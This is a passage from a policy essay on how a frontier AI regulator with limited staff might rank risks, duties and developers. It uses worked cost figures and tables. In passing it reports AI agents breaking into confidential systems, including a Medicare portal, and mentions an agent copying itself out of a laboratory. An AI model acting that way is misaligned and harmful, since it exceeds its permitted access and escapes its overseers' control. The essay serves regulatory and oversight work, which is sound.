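The Strategist reports that experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities first when they considered likelihood and severity together. Harm counted as moderate from nine deaths or A$20 million of damage, and as high impact from 41 deaths or A$200 million. Loss of control was the threat that the fewest experts thought likely, but 54% expected it to kill more than 1,000 people or do comparable damage if it happened.

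Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI act, and the results support its case. However, one of its scenarios has since come close to happening. In August 2025 it described an agent that was asked to do market research and broke into confidential databases. Ten months later, an OpenAI agent doing health research broke into the Medicare portal.

The Australian survey also groups cyberattacks with biological and other weapons, so neither survey helps an official choose between cyber offence and biology. Both predate the break-ins of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* adds the views of 111 national security practitioners, who may know more than the survey respondents about how attackers choose their weapons but have no more past disasters to learn from. The AI Office could get more useful numbers by asking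 its Scientific Panel to estimate the risk in each domain separately, along with the share of each risk that a particular inspection might remove.

### Ranking duties instead of risks

A regulator can avoid some of this guesswork by ranking the duties it enforces. Securing model weights, for example, reduces both cyber and biological risk and makes it harder for an AI agent to copy itself out of a laboratory. Incident reporting and controls on internal use also help with several kinds of risk.

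Suppose six staff-months on weight security would remove 1% of the cyber risk, 2% of the biological risk and 1% of the loss-of-control risk. With the original figures, this would prevent €6 million, €50 million and €10 million of expected harm, a total of €66 million. The table compares this file with the others using both probabilities for the biological risk.

| File | Value per staff-month if biology is 0.5% | Value per staff-month if biology is 0.1% |
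|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | €12.5 million | €2.5 million |
| Weight security | €11 million | €4.3 million |
| Loss of control | €5 million | €5 million |
| Cyber offence | €3 million | €3 million |

Weight security comes second either way. An official who is unsure about biology can start there with little risk of having chosen badly.

A company's management also affects every risk domain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment that requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector could ask who holds each responsibility. If the same executive approves releases and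 provides assurance about them, that is a weakness in how the company manages cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because testing one model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about the company. The AI Office seems to have organised its August requests by duty too, since Mätzler ties the extra safety questions to Article 55.

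A company can secure its model weights well and still have a classifier for biological misuse that an expert can bypass in ten minutes, so a regulator that ranks by duty needs specialists in each domain.

### A minimum for every domain and some random inspections

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the American advocacy group ARI, would write five risk domains into statute: offensive cyber capability, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, autonomy (including loss of control), and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The regulator could add domains but not remove any. Private auditors might eventually do much of the examining, but the government would always do some in every domain so that its staff could still check the auditors' work.

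A small office has a similar reason to keep a minimum number of staff on each risk. If it moves its biologists to cyber cases for two years, it will not have a biology team ready when the evidence changes. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Keeping four people on each of the EU's four main risk domains would take 16 of them and leave 20 to assign according to the ranking.

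With the original figures, this protection reduces the harm prevented by €9.5 million for every month moved from biology to cyber offence. The minimum should therefore be just large enough to maintain expertise and find obvious faults.

ARI proposes regular scheduled examinations, with extra ones when prompted by an incident report or a whistleblower. Adding random inspections would test the ranking. If inspectors find as many serious faults in randomly selected cases as in those they choose using the ranking, the ranking is not working.

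With so few developers, the office could choose random inspections by drawing from all combinations of a developer and a duty. Eight developers with five main duties each make 40 combinations. If the office draws six a year, each developer has a 58% chance of at least one random inspection. But if there are serious faults in four of the 40 combinations, the six inspections have only a 49% chance of covering at least one of those four. Random inspection is therefore a useful supplement, but a year of clean results would not show that the industry is safe.

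### Dividing the work among agencies

Some work belongs with regulators that already know the subject. The Strategist points out that in Australia, the medicines regulator is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but no one is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. An office for frontier AI should spend its time on those risks.

A regulator with limited staff can hand a case to another agency only if that agency is ready to take it. In the EU, national authorities handle much of the enforcement for high-risk AI systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026) reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

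Regulators of the same developer could also share the work. If the AI Office and three American states each spent six months checking how well one company secures its model weights, the checks would take 24 months of work in total. If one regulator led and the other three each spent a month reviewing its findings, the total would fall to nine months. They would need rules to protect trade secrets, and each state would still need evidence that its own courts accept. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

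Saeri and colleagues warn that a responsibility spread across many bodies may end up with none of them. A written agreement naming one lead agency for each shared duty would reduce that risk.

### Four invented developers

To choose among developers, an office can combine the criteria in five steps:

1. Read the compute figures and published test results for every model above the threshold, and give low priority to those well behind the best.
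2. Estimate how much of the total risk comes from each developer, mainly from what its models can do.
3. Use the developer's safety record to estimate how much of that risk an inspection would remove.
4. Check what the law allows the office to demand.
5. Ask what the office would lose by waiting.

With the original figures, the total expected loss from cyber offence, biology and loss of control is €4.1 billion a year. Suppose four developers account for 90% of it and each inspection takes six staff-months.

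| Developer | Annual revenue | Best model | Safety record | Share of total risk | Share of its risk removed | Value per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | €200 million | 2 months behind the leader | No safety framework | 25% | 4% | €6.8 million |
| Elm | €3 billion | 5 months behind; will publish its weights in 2 months | Good framework, but no tests with safeguards removed | 20% | 3% | €4.1 million |
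| Alder | €40 billion | The leader | Reports incidents early | 40% | 1% | €2.7 million |
| Cedar | €60 billion | 14 months behind | Often reports late | 5% | 5% | €1.7 million |

Ranking the four by revenue would give the reverse order. Ranking by capability alone would put Alder first, and ranking by record alone might lead the regulator to inspect Cedar, whose models can do little harm.

The biological probability affects the order of developers less than the order of risks. If that probability is 0.1% and each developer's share is similar across all the risks, all four values fall by about half and the order stays the same. Alder's position depends more on the guess that an inspection would remove only 1% of its risk. If the figure were 2.5%, Alder would tie with Birch. The office should test that guess by sending Alder a few written questions before leaving it until later.

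Timing can also change the order. Three inspectors could finish inspecting Elm in the two months before it publishes its weights. If they wait until afterwards, they may lose three-quarters of the benefit. A two-month delay at Birch loses perhaps a sixth of the year's benefit. Inspecting Elm first prevents about €59 million of expected harm, compared with about €47 million if Birch goes first.

Officials in California would rank the developers differently, because Birch's revenue is too low for the state's heavier duties and penalties to apply. An inquiry into Birch would remove very little risk, however great the danger, so the Attorney General would do better to question Elm or Alder.

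The comparison also assumes that officials can read the companies' test results in the same way. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (Martino Lena, 2026), a column for Tech Policy Press, gives an example of why this is hard. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success because the model might have been able to do the task but unwilling. A model that completes 40 tasks out of 100 and refuses 30 would score 70% under this rule, but 40% if refusals counted as failures. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points where developers make such judgements, and have every developer explain its choices against that list. Officials could then see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest, and ask why.

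### Consumer and child-safety cases

Attorneys general who enforce the frontier laws also protect consumers and children. In 2026 at least some of them were pursuing OpenAI over both harm to its users and the Hugging Face break-in. A critic can fairly object that a lawyer assigned to the risk of a pandemic can't also help a family whose child a chatbot has already harmed.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts rated false or misleading information almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks (averages of 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of one to five). This is some evidence against the criticism that the formula favours catastrophes because an official can always imagine a larger loss. The experts also judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable groups for nearly every risk.

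Documented harm can still rank high, because its probability is 100% and investigators often know the remedy. Suppose a chatbot's design causes €200 million of harm to teenagers each year, and ten staff-months of work would remove 20% of it. The file is then worth €4 million per staff-month, more than the cyber file and more than the biology file at the lower probability. If elected officials decide harm to children should count double, the value rises to €8 million, and the file also ranks above loss of control.

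Some inspections can serve both purposes. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and help with self-harm among the risks a frontier audit should cover, alongside misuse and model theft. An inspector who examines how a company monitors conversations about pathogens can also ask how it responds when a user talks about suicide.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers fees, which could pay for staff that consumer protection would never have had. California charges no such fees, so the objection is stronger there. Its Attorney General could set a minimum number of staff for child-safety cases, as an AI office might for biology, and publish each year how many staff-months went to each kind of work.
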